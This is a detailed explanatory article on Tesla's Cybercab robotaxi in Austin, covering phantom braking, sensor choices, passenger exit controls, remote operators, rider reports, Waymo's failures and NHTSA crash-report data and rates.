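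Waiting for more images reduces false alarms but delays braking for real obstacles. If software made ten judgements a second and wrongly detected an obstacle in 1 of every 10,000, a ten-minute ride of 6,000 judgements would have a 45% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. Requiring three detections in a row would almost eliminate those false alarms but would add 0.2 seconds before braking, or about 3 metres at 35 mph. In practice, errors tend to occur in consecutive images. A shadow that looks solid in one image will probably look solid in the next, so repeated checking helps less than it would if errors were independent.

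Tesla warns Model S drivers that the car may slow unexpectedly because it has wrongly detected a traffic light or stop sign, so these can cause unexplained slowing as well as false obstacles. A passenger looking for something in the road would see no reason for the car to slow.

Some braking that seems pointless turns out to be right. Elluswamy played a recording of a Tesla braking at about 4 m/s² on a highway because a car ahead had begun to spin. The Tesla braked before the spinning car hit the barrier and bounced back into the Tesla's lane, so a passenger looking at a phone would have felt the braking before there was any collision to see.

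Clarkson's encounter with the self-driving shopping cart was a different problem, because the obstacle was real and the car had to predict what the cart would do next. Elluswamy showed one Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, and another reversing and driving around geese that were standing still. A delivery robot may be harder to deal with than either if it is programmed to wait for cars, because each machine then waits for the other. That could explain what Clarkson saw, though nobody has reported which way the cart was heading or whether it was moving.

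### Would radar or lidar help?

Driving makes it harder to judge distance from camera images. Elluswamy explained that cars mostly travel straight ahead, so their cameras record little of a scene from the side, and standard methods of reconstructing a scene in three dimensions work badly on the footage. In his comparison, Tesla's network gives much better results from the same images, but those results are still inferences. Lidar would show a shadow as part of a flat road, and radar works through fog and glare.

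Adding a second sensor doesn't automatically reduce both missed obstacles and false alarms. Suppose a camera system misses 1 obstacle in 1,000 and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 clear scenes, and a second sensor has the same error rates but errs independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, it misses only 1 obstacle in a million, but false alarms roughly double. If it brakes only when both do, false alarms drop to 1 in 100 million clear scenes, but missed obstacles roughly double. Engineers do better by weighting each sensor according to its strengths, for example by relying on lidar to tell whether a dark patch has any height.

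Simpler kinds of radar locate objects only roughly, so a metal sign or a bridge above the road can look like a stopped vehicle in the lane. A car that relies too heavily on such radar will brake when nothing is in its way. This is a reason to leave radar out, but a weaker reason to leave out lidar, which locates objects far more precisely.

Tesla's broader argument is that its approach scales. Elluswamy argued that the same network works across different vehicles, places and weather conditions, and that Tesla's huge fleet of customers' cars supplies rare situations that would be hard to stage. The cars record these events, and his team trains on the most useful examples. He contrasted this approach with rivals' systems, which Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* called "sensor-heavy". Leaving out lidar also makes each car cheaper, which matters because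 Tesla hopes to run millions of them.

Sceptics answer that a camera cannot record what fog, darkness or glare hides from it, however much data Tesla has. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan* says Waymo's combination of sensors can detect pedestrians and cars that a human driver might struggle to see. Federal investigators are examining crashes of Teslas running FSD (Supervised) in fog and sun glare, The Texas Tribune reports. Passengers in a Cybercab cannot turn the climate system off completely, partly because air may need to keep flowing to help the car see out. Tesla's *Robotaxi First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for the Model Y service, allows robotaxis to drive in light and moderate rain, fog and snow but not in heavy rain or on icy roads.

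The sceptics are more convincing about phantom braking, at least when shadows or other flat shapes cause it, because lidar would usually rule these out as obstacles. The dispute matters much less for red lights. Neither radar nor lidar can read a signal's colour, so Waymo's cars need cameras for that too. If Clarkson's car did run red lights, the more relevant differences are Tesla's lack of detailed maps and its use of a single network.

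### Finding somewhere to stop

Tesla does not explain how a Cybercab chooses where to drop off a passenger, but The Autopian's *The First Responder's Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released* quotes the company's plan for how the car should pull over for a police car. The car takes the first safe place available and tries not to enter or block private driveways. On a highway, it first moves to the rightmost lane and may need some time to find a place.

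An ordinary drop-off probably involves similar checks and a few more, such as avoiding fire hydrants and cycle lanes. The Cybercab's doors need room to swing open, so a space beside a post or a tree may be long enough for the car but awkward for the passenger. Human taxi drivers often stop for half a minute where they shouldn't, and passengers get used to it, but a car that obeys the signs will drive past those places.

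The car may pass other spaces because it is moving too fast to stop gently. At 25 mph, a car braking at a gentle 2 m/s² needs about 35 metres to stop, including a 0.3-second delay. If parked cars hide a gap until it is 20 metres away, the car would have to brake at nearly 4 m/s² to use it, with traffic behind. The passenger, who sees the gap as the car draws level with it, may think the car has ignored it. The car then has to find another gap or go round the block.

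These reasons can explain a few missed spaces, but they become less convincing the longer the search lasts. Even at an average of 15 mph, a car covers a quarter of a mile every minute, and few stretches of that length in Austin have nowhere legal to stop. A search lasting several minutes would suggest that the software's criteria were too strict or that it was failing to recognise suitable places.

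### What a passenger can do

Tesla's rider instructions distinguish between ending the ride and opening the door. A passenger who wants to get out early generally has to do the first before the second. The controls work differently depending on whether the car is still driving:

| Control | While the car is driving | Once it has parked at the destination |
|---|---|---|
| "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Starts a search for a place at the roadside | Not needed |
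| Stop button in the ceiling | Starts the same search, ends the ride and calls support | Not needed |
| "Support" on the screen | Calls Tesla's staff | Calls Tesla's staff |
| Door icons on the screen | Tesla does not explain | Open the door |
| Door lever, light pull | Does not stop the ride | Opens the door |
| Door lever, full pull | Releases the door, and the car should stop in its lane | Releases the door, but Tesla reserves this for emergencies and power failures |

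The app can also open the doors and change the destination during a ride. The door button Al Bayan mentioned is on the outside of the car, below the window, so it would not have helped Clarkson in his seat.

At the end of a normal trip, the car shifts into Park and flashes its hazard lights. The passenger then touches an "Open" icon in the middle of the screen or gently lifts the lever. If the car detects something in the door's path, the icon changes to "Hold to Open", and the passenger has to keep a finger on it while the door moves. Someone who only tapped it could think they were locked in. After a collision, the doors should unlock automatically.

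If Clarkson's car had only stopped in traffic before setting off again, it would not have displayed the "Open" icon that appears at the end of a trip. Flashing hazard lights would have shown that the trip was over, but no press account mentions them.

Tesla does not list talking to the digital assistant as a way to stop a ride, which is consistent with Clarkson's spoken requests never having reached the driving software. Tesla also sets no maximum time or distance for pulling over and says only that the car should stop as soon as it safely can. The car could therefore spend several minutes looking for a place to stop without contradicting the instructions.

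Tesla's instructions could make a passenger hesitate. Tesla first recommends "Pull Over" when the situation is not immediately dangerous. Then, below its description of the door lever, it warns passengers not to use "these methods" unless there is immediate danger. The warning probably refers to the lever, but a worried passenger could reasonably think it covers the buttons too.

The Cybercab should also respond to more than its buttons. Tesla designed it to stop driving itself and park if a passenger's seat belt comes undone or a door opens and stays open. Tesla describes this feature to emergency crews, not to passengers. It tells passengers to keep their belts on for the whole trip, and undoing one in a moving car to make it stop would be a poor idea.

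### What remote operators can and cannot do

Tesla described what its remote operators may do in a letter of 26 March 2026, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. They step in when a passenger or the driving software requests help. They can speak to the passenger, advise the car, change its path or destination, lock or unlock the doors, restart its systems and move it a short distance forwards or backwards. Tesla wrote the letter before the Cybercab launched, when its Austin service used Model Ys. But the Cybercab manual for emergency crews also tells them to ask Tesla to move a stuck car remotely, according to Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs*.

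Operators may also drive the car directly, only as a last resort. They can take control when it is moving at 2 mph or less, and cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Elsewhere in the letter, Tesla wrote that direct control must start from a standstill. Under either rule, nobody at Tesla could have taken over Clarkson's car in moving traffic and steered it to the kerb. An operator could have given it a new destination or path, and unlocked the doors once it had stopped.

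Waymo, by contrast, told Markey in a letter that its remote staff never drive and that its software can reject their advice. Human error is still a risk, however. A Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information, according to federal investigators cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Bad advice could in principle also send a car through a red light, although nothing suggests that an operator was involved when Clarkson's car reportedly ran one.

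Tesla's operators do not watch every ride. They work through a queue of requests, and Tesla's software decides which car each operator connects to, so they cannot stop a car that runs a red light without asking for help. Connection delays would make it unrealistic for them to intervene in time anyway. Markey's staff found that other companies' average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and a car at 35 mph travels nearly 5 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla gave no figures for its own delay. Like the six other companies Markey questioned, it also refused to say how often its remote staff step in.

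Clarkson's first car, which never moved, was a more suitable case for remote help. If it had been waiting for him to fasten his belt, shut the boot or touch "Start Ride", the representative would presumably have told him so. Instead, the representative told him to book another car, which suggests a fault that the representative could not clear quickly. Tesla wrote that a car must pass a check of its systems and its connection before it will accept remote commands, so a fault in either could have left the representative able only to talk. Tesla logs all remote actions, so the logs should show whether anyone tried to restart or move the first car, and whether an operator ever connected to the second.

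## Other reports and videos of robotaxi rides

Other passengers had reported Tesla robotaxis breaking traffic rules before Clarkson did. They filmed several violations on the service's first day in June 2025, and more have followed. But most of the known cases involve Model Ys, many with a safety monitor aboard, and some headlines overstate the evidence that Tesla's robotaxis run red lights. None of the main accounts closely matches Clarkson's main complaint, that the car would not stop and let him out.

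| Date | Vehicle | Tesla employee aboard? | What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Model Y | Yes | Drove into an oncoming lane after a failed left turn | Passenger's video |
| July 2025 | Model Y | Yes | Tried to cross a railway as a train approached | Passenger's posts |
| Probably 2025 | Model Y | Yes | Turned left from the wrong lane, reportedly on red | Passenger's video |
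| Unclear | Tesla in San Francisco | Probably | Stopped at a red light, then drove through it | Testers' written account |
| August 2026 | Model Y | No | Pushed through plastic posts | Passenger's video |
| September 2026 | Cybercab | No | Took 70 minutes over a 10-minute trip | Passenger's written post |
| September 2026 | Cybercab | No | Stopped each time a man got in its way | Video from the street |
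| Autumn 2026 | Cybercab | No | Ran red lights, braked for nothing, was slow to stop | Clarkson's column |

### Red lights, false braking and getting out

The nearest match to Clarkson's red lights is an influencer's video from inside a Tesla robotaxi. According to FuelArc News' *Tesla Robotaxi Stops Mid-Intersection After Running a Red Light*, the car turned left from the wrong lane against a red light. It stopped in the middle of the junction when the safety monitor stepped in, and blocked traffic for 45 seconds before finishing the turn. The influencer called this "impressive". A viewer replied that the lights were green when the car entered the junction. Both accounts of the lights could be right if the signal was green for going straight on but red for turning left.

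The other case, from San Francisco, appears in flyingpenguin's *Tesla Blows Red Light in Robotaxi Competition. Fails Immediately*, a blog post hostile to Tesla. It quotes testers who gave a Waymo and a Tesla the same route. In the last half-mile, the Tesla stopped at a red light, then drove through the junction before the light turned green. It can't have been running a yellow light or, if the testers described it correctly, making a lawful right turn. The car may have responded to a green light meant for another lane. California requires a supervising driver in Tesla's passenger service, so someone could probably have braked.

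There are many more such reports about FSD (Supervised). The Texas Tribune reports that federal investigators are examining dozens of incidents in which cars using FSD ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road.

The best-known footage of robotaxi braking dates from the first days of the service. Edward Niedermeyer, a journalist and longtime critic of Tesla, filmed a robotaxi braking hard twice in traffic, apparently because of parked police cars that were not in its way. To a passenger, this would have felt like phantom braking, though it doesn't quite qualify because the police cars were real.

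In September 2026, a Cybercab passenger published a Reddit post titled "My Cybercab held me hostage for an hour." The passenger had booked a trip within north Austin that normally takes about 10 minutes by highway, and it took 70. The app had estimated the fare, which came to $20, but not the journey time. Lambert treats the title as a joke, though it sounds like support for Clarkson's last complaint, because passengers can end a ride at any time, as other riders pointed out.

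Riders suggested a plausible reason for the detour. The car could not use highways and, they said, Tesla's robotaxis also avoid level crossings, so it followed a railway line south to a bridge in East Austin. If Clarkson's car was also avoiding certain roads near his destination, it would have had fewer ways to turn round after missing a stopping place. This is speculation, because nobody has published his route.

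Robotaxis can also stop too readily. Tesla's have dropped passengers off in the middle of traffic, according to *Waymo taxi terrifies passengers after running red light*. Waymo's cars seem to have a milder version of the problem. A single parking habit led to 64 of their 83 tickets in Austin, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). To avoid such tickets, a company can restrict where its cars stop, but this leads to longer searches like the one Clarkson described.

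### Wrong lanes, a railway crossing and a row of posts

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla mostly limited its June 2025 launch to invited investors, analysts and influencers. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla Robotaxi videos show speeding, driving into wrong lane* (2025) describes a video from one early passenger, Rob Maurer, an investor who used to host a podcast about Tesla. The car entered a junction in a left-turn-only lane, hesitated, swerved right and drove into an empty lane meant for oncoming traffic. It then crossed a double yellow line to get back, while someone honked. Two other passengers posted videos of rides in which the car went over the speed limit.

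Futurism describes a car that jerked its steering wheel from side to side in a junction and then crossed double yellow lines into a left-turn lane. This could well be the same ride as Maurer's, so anyone tallying incidents from press reports could easily count it twice. A separate video showed a robotaxi doing 27 mph in a 15 mph zone.

The launch is one of the few occasions when the number of rides is roughly known. A separate Fortune article (2025) reported that a photograph of Tesla's control room showed 112 rides and 499 miles on the first day. Three posts showing violations would mean that at least 1 ride in 37 included one. The share could be lower if Tesla's staff took the photograph before the day's rides were over, or higher if other passengers did not notice or report violations. Human drivers also often speed, so the wrong-lane episode matters more than the other two.

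Three weeks later, a safety monitor prevented what could have been a fatal crash. Joe Tegtmeyer, a passenger, posted that his car failed to react at a railway crossing as a train approached, and that the monitor had to stop it until the train passed. He called the 42-minute ride "almost perfect", and Hetzner (2025), in *'Elon is gambling'*, notes that he then argued for more cars on the road.

A Cybercab has no monitor to do this. If riders are right that the robotaxis now avoid level crossings, Tesla may be routing them that way because of the danger. That would be sensible, but it would not show whether the software can handle a crossing.

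In August 2026 a Model Y carrying passengers, with nobody in the driver's seat, turned right into a corner of an Austin junction that the city had closed to traffic with flexible plastic posts. The car stopped, crept forward and then pushed through the posts. Nobody was hurt. The passenger who posted the video uses the service often, according to Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards*, and Google Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024.

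Accounts of the same footage differ on whether the car backed up. TechRadar's *Tesla's Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards* describes it backing up between attempts, but Potter writes in *Tesla Robotaxi Pushes Through Austin Bollards* that it crept forward instead of backing out. The car's hesitation suggests that its software had detected the posts. The software probably then chose the wrong response, perhaps because it judged the gap between two posts wide enough to drive through. The car should have treated the posts as a barrier but didn't, which is the reverse of phantom braking.

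A few weeks earlier, Elluswamy had told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles unsupervised with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The incident with the bollards happened later, so it does not directly contradict his claim. But a company can keep its count of "notable" incidents at zero by defining the word narrowly, and Potter asks whether Tesla would count a case like the one with the bollards.

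### Rides that went well

The day before Al Bayan relayed Clarkson's story, the technology magazine T3 published a very different verdict, Lowe's (2026) *I rode in Cybercab and now think Waymo's days could be numbered*. Lowe had also gone to Austin to try the car. He wrongly called it the first level 5 vehicle open to the public; Tesla itself declared the software to be level 4. That error weakens his forecast for Waymo, but not his account of how the ride felt. Tesla influencers were among the first to ride in the Cybercab in September, and one called it very smooth, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*.

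Reports of good rides need the same scrutiny as Clarkson's report of a bad one. In the earlier invented example, a passenger has a 99% chance of a ride without a red-light violation in the careless car and a 99.99% chance in the careful one, so one pleasant review does little to show which car it was. About 70 randomly chosen rides, all without a violation, would double the odds that the car is the careful one.

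In a favourable video from September 2026, a man hides behind a pole and jumps into the street in front of a Cybercab, which stops. He then runs alongside it and tries again. Carscoops' *PSA* reports that the car stopped every time, though on the last attempt he did not step into the road. A Jeep driver stuck behind the Cybercab had to change lanes.

This is better evidence of quick reactions than an uneventful ride, because the man created a danger the car had to respond to. But there were only a handful of attempts, and a car that failed to stop one time in five would still stop three times in a row about half the time.

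At least two Tesla enthusiasts did something similar that month. One, who posts as Dirty Tesla, wrote that the Cybercab seemed to react even if he only moved his legs. Tesla then banned him from its robotaxis for seven days for unsafe behaviour, according to the Chinese blogger 瓦砾村夫 (*Cybercab开出第一张罚单*, 2026). A car that brakes when somebody on the pavement moves a leg is likely to avoid hitting a careless pedestrian, but it will also brake quite often when nobody steps out. A passenger looking straight ahead might call that phantom braking, so Dirty Tesla's praise and Clarkson's complaint could both describe the same cautious setting.

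Carscoops reproduces a post by an investor who worried that someone could trap a robotaxi by repeatedly stepping in front of it, and that passengers in a Cybercab couldn't drive away.

In November Musk reposted a video of a Cybercab stopping while a human driver carried on. The car may well have done better than the driver that time, but one video can't show how often human drivers do better than the car. Musk also has an obvious interest in sharing videos that make the Cybercab look good.

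### Waymo's failures

Waymo has been carrying passengers without a driver for much longer than Tesla, and its cars also run red lights. In October 2025 the actress Mikayla Petrilla posted a seven-second video, viewed about a million times, of her Waymo crossing a junction while she shouted that it was running the light. Weedston (2025) reports in *You just ran the light!* that the signal turned yellow as the car approached and red as it crossed. *Waymo taxi terrifies passengers after running red light* says the car drove over a pedestrian crossing well after the light had changed. The crossing could have been legal by the first account but not by the second, so the video leaves room for the same kind of doubt as Clarkson's account.

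A Dallas case from May 2026 is clearer and stronger evidence than either of the Tesla cases. Another motorist's dashboard camera recorded a Waymo running a red light at a busy junction on Irving Boulevard and driving through moving traffic, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. No injuries were reported, and Waymo was working on the problem. *Fox 4 KDFW News Feature* (2026), from the Center for Autonomy, a research group at the University of Texas, describes the incident as widely shared.

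Waymo's cars have also repeatedly passed stopped school buses, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The Austin school district counted about 20 violations in the autumn of 2025, and the remote worker's mistake explains only one case. Cameras on the buses record passing vehicles whether or not the footage is interesting, so this count is less distorted than a collection of viral clips.

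On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that its cars hit nothing. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets. Tesla's Cybercabs did not use highways in their first weeks, so they could not have made this mistake. A simple comparison of the two companies' incidents is unfair to Waymo, because Tesla's service attempted less and had fewer chances to fail in public.

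### Which rides the public sees

The number of alarming clips in circulation depends on much more than how well the cars drive:

number of clips = rides × errors per ride × share of errors that someone records and spreads

When the Cybercab launched, Waymo had more than 4,000 cars and Tesla had about 200 without safety monitors. If each car gave the same number of rides, Waymo gave about 20 times as many as Tesla. If Waymo's cars also made errors only a tenth as often per ride, and people were equally likely to share clips of either company's errors, there would still be about twice as many clips of Waymo's. Someone scrolling through them would conclude that Waymo was the worse driver.

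The last term in the formula also differs between companies and changes over time. A clip of a new, gold-coloured car without a steering wheel will attract more attention than one of a familiar Waymo. Tesla has many admirers who film their rides and many critics who search those videos for mistakes. Some admirers own Tesla shares, and the company chose most of the passengers at the first launch, so favourable posts from that period are weak evidence. An admirer's report of a serious error is more convincing, because admirers have reason not to post one. Maurer's wrong-lane video and Tegtmeyer's account of the railway crossing are examples.

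A livestream is better evidence than an edited clip because the passenger starts broadcasting before knowing how the ride will go. But two of the promoters' livestreams on launch day lasted only five and three minutes, which left little time for anything to go wrong.

The FSD Community Tracker collects reports from Tesla owners who log problems with FSD (Supervised) as they drive. Unlike individual videos, it also includes uneventful miles, so its data can be used to estimate how often problems occur. In July 2025, according to Hetzner, it showed one critical disengagement, in which the driver had to take over for safety, about every 340 miles. That would be about once in 76 robotaxi rides at the launch-day average of 4.5 miles per ride. Elias Martinez, who hosts the tracker, thought the robotaxi software performed much like the version he was testing. The figure is too old to apply to the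 Cybercab, and the volunteers do not drive a random sample of roads.

### What people think of driverless cars

Most Americans were wary of driverless cars before the Cybercab reached the public. In Pew's February 2026 survey, seven in ten adults were uncomfortable with riding in one, 16% were "somewhat" comfortable, and only 7% were "extremely" or "very" comfortable. The Texas Tribune reports that in Gallup's 2025 polling, more people than in 2018 considered all or mostly human-driven cars the safest option. The polls do not show why people remained wary as driverless cars became more widely used. Tesla may have an additional problem, as nearly six in ten adults told Pew in January that they viewed Musk unfavourably.

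A passenger's discomfort does not show how dangerous a ride is, and some passengers have good reasons to prefer a car without a driver. Jessie Wolinsky, a legally blind video blogger, told California regulators in 2023 that she felt safe in a Waymo in a way she never had before, because she could travel alone without fear of harassment or assault.

Experiments help explain why a few clips of robotaxis making mistakes can do so much damage to people's trust in them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between forecasts made by a person and by a statistical model. Participants who had watched the model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Forecasting is very different from riding in a taxi, but passengers who reacted the same way would reject a robotaxi after one mistake that they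 would forgive in a human driver.

People do not always blame the machine more, however. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues had participants judge hypothetical fatal crashes in cars with control shared between a human and a machine. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. A safety monitor or a driver using FSD (Supervised) may therefore take some of the blame that would otherwise fall on Tesla's software, but a Cybercab has no human driver to share it.

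## Crash reports and miles driven

By mid-November 2026, about two months after the Cybercab's launch, Tesla had reported eight crashes involving the car to NHTSA. Four happened in driverless service, each with the Cybercab going 5 mph or less. In the other four, a test driver was on board and Tesla's driver assistance was on. The count comes from a summary by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, reproduced in AutoSpies' *Tesla's Cybercab Is Already Racking Up The Crashes* (2026).

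Tesla has to file these reports whether or not anyone filmed the crash, which makes them a fairer sample than passengers' videos. But they cover only collisions and do not include the number of miles the cars drove without one.

### The eight Cybercab crashes

Loynds (2026) describes four crashes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, and another crossed a pavement and came down off the kerb at 3 mph. A car hit a Cybercab in a car park, and a vehicle ran into the back of one in traffic. These are probably the four driverless crashes, and only the pothole and the kerb look like mistakes by the Cybercab. The speeds are the Cybercab's own, so a crash recorded at low speed could still be a hard impact. If a driver hit a stationary Cybercab at 30 mph, the filing would list the Cybercab's speed as 0 mph.

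The crashes with test drivers happened in Austin, Philadelphia, Tampa and Lehi, Utah. In Lehi, a Cybercab hit an SUV at 11 mph, and nobody went to hospital. The most serious crash was probably in Philadelphia, where a Cybercab hit a car on a highway at 53 mph. According to Loynds, the filing for that crash lists injuries as "unknown".

Press accounts disagree about who was hurt. The Turkish technology site Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says that two crashes caused injuries, both during higher-speed tests with a driver. Loynds describes a minor injury that needed hospital treatment after a crash in Austin at only 5 mph, which doesn't fit that account. The pothole crash is the only one Loynds lists at that speed, so the injured person may have been a passenger in a driverless car, but could also have been the test driver in the supervised Austin crash.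 It is too early to say that driverless Cybercabs have injured nobody.

An injury listed in a filing can also be less certain than it sounds. In September, a driverless Model Y carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. Tesla's report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, lists a minor injury with hospitalisation because one rider "alleged they sought medical care".

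The filings also lag behind events. In late November, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, analysed the latest release in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* and found robotaxi crashes only up to September. The four driverless Cybercab crashes therefore probably happened in the car's first four weeks of service rather than over two months. Tesla was using only "a small number" of Cybercabs at the launch, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Nobody has published how far those cars drove, so there is no crash rate for the Cybercab alone.

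### What Tesla has to report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the rules for reporting crashes. It took effect in June 2025, the month Tesla's robotaxi service began. It defines a crash as a physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything. For example, if a Cybercab braked for no reason and two cars behind it collided, Tesla would have to report the crash.

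The duty to report a crash applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it was over. A customer's complaint or a press report counts as notice and starts the deadline, even if the company has not verified the crash. Late, incomplete or false reports can lead to fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

What a company must report depends on how serious the crash was and which kind of system was driving:

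| Event | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | Only if the car also has an automated driving system |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
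| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |
| A red light run, needless braking or a missed stop, with no collision | No report | No report |

Because of the difference between the two columns, a driverless Cybercab that scrapes a kerb belongs in NHTSA's data, but a supervised one that does the same does not. Of the eight Cybercab crashes, the four supervised ones therefore include only those serious enough to, for example, set off an airbag or put somebody in hospital, unless Tesla filed more than it had to, so they were bound to look worse than the four driverless ones.

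Electrek concluded from the eight crashes that speed is the biggest limitation of Tesla's self-driving programme. Tesla reported no fast crashes in driverless service, and it would have had to report any that occurred. But there may have been none only because the cars spent their first weeks on slow streets. The data on supervised crashes leave out the minor ones, so they cannot show that the software gets worse as speed rises.

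NHTSA sorts crashes by the type of system engaged, so Cybercabs appear in two separate lists. The driver-assistance list also contains customers' Teslas and is far longer. Motorhead counts 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployment in it for the first nine months of 2026. Those cars had human drivers who were supposed to be supervising, and customers' Teslas vastly outnumber the robotaxis, so the total is weak evidence about the robotaxis' safety.

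### Why a red light leaves no trace

NHTSA describes the reporting obligations under this order as specific to crashes. If Clarkson's Cybercab ran several red lights without hitting anything, Tesla did not have to report it under the order. Nor did it have to report the braking, the long search for a stopping place or the first car that never moved. The lack of a matching report is therefore not evidence for or against his account.

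Cars can also break traffic rules often and still have few collisions. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses in Austin, but those violations would have produced crash reports only if there had been collisions. NHTSA received a petition with three video links alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in school zones. The agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes related to the allegation.

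The data make it less likely that Tesla's robotaxis often drive straight across busy junctions on red, because some of those crossings would end in a collision at more than walking pace. But most red-light violations are less dangerous. If, hypothetically, one in 500 led to a crash, the cars could run hundreds of red lights before a crash appeared in the data.

### What Tesla used to hide

A filing states when and where the crash happened, how fast the car was going, what it hit, how badly anyone was hurt and whether the automated system was engaged. It also includes a narrative of a few sentences in the company's own words. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold only three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was operating within its set conditions, and the narrative. They are supposed to mark only the words that need protecting.

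Until May 2026, Tesla marked the entire narrative in each of its crash reports as confidential. It was the only company with automated driving systems to do so, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Readers could see, for example, that a robotaxi had been in a crash at 4 mph, but not whether it had hit something or been hit. Tesla then released all 17 narratives, and its filings on the crashes in August 2026 also include readable narratives.

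The narratives made the record look better for Tesla. Electrek, often a harsh critic, concluded that the software was not at fault in most of the 17 crashes. The average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire, and several robotaxis were standing still when a vehicle hit them. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13237* describes a robotaxi that had stopped at a red light in November 2025 when a person on a motor scooter moved into the gap behind it. Its *Report 13781-13648* describes another that was waiting at a red light in January when it and a city bus collided.

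The robotaxi caused others, but they were very minor. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-13646* describes a Model Y reversing into an empty parking space at 2 mph when a rear tyre touched the corner of a kerb, which few human drivers would report. *Report 13781-13644*, also from Platform Aeronaut, describes a Model Y going through a narrow gap between a parked tow truck and a parked car at 4 mph.

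NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* warns that the public crash reports may be incomplete or unverified. Tesla first reported a crash in July 2025 as property damage only, then added in December that it had caused minor injuries and hospitalisation, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). The injury details for the Cybercab crashes could also change. Tesla has filed some reports late, which it blamed on a fault in its data collection, according to NHTSA (2025). It released its crash narratives by filing updated reports, so counting reports instead of crashes counts some crashes twice.

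### Crashes with a remote operator driving

In five of the robotaxi crashes, a person at Tesla was driving the car remotely when it hit something. All five happened before the Cybercab entered service, and none was among the eight Cybercab crashes.

In Austin in July 2025, a safety monitor could not get a car to move forward, so an operator took over, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator took control to help with navigation and crashed. Both cars had a safety monitor behind the wheel and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. In May, an operator drove into a tree stump in Houston.

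Lambert (2026), in *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows*, added two more crashes from August. A Model Y in Dallas was stuck between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV, and a remote operator touched the SUV while moving the Model Y forwards at 0.4 mph. In an Austin alley, a remote operator hit a dumpster at about 1 mph.

Tesla reports only collisions, which explains Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in the data ended in one. If operators had moved stuck cars 5,000 times without hitting anything, none of those takeovers would appear. Calculating how often takeovers end in a collision would require the total number of takeovers, which Tesla refused to give Senator Markey.

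The data may also miss some crashes with an operator driving. A company has to report a crash only if the automated system was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before it. If an operator had been driving slowly along an alley for a minute before hitting a post, the company might not have to report the crash. The rule may also explain why Tesla described its automated system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes although a human was driving, which Motorhead finds suspicious.

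Motorhead found no crash with a remote operator driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. Waymo's remote staff never drive, so the company avoids this kind of mistake. In four of the five Tesla crashes, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. The first car Clarkson booked also got stuck. Tesla's use of remote drivers to free stuck cars added a small risk of a crash.

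### How often the robotaxis crash

Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) put Tesla's total at 14 in February. By November, Motorhead had counted 43 crashes, of which 19 involved cars with safety monitors and 24 driverless cars. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, which Tesla publishes only occasionally. Early in 2026 it indicated that its robotaxis had covered roughly 700,000 paid miles through November. Electrek, quoted in DSHR's Blog (2026), extrapolated that trend to about 800,000 miles by mid-January. Fourteen crashes in 800,000 miles is one every 57,000 miles. For the driverless cars, Motorhead reports nearly 2 million miles through September, the latest figure available. With 24 crashes, that is about one every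 83,000 miles. If rides averaged 4.5 miles, as they did on Tesla's launch day, that would be one reported crash in roughly 18,500 rides.

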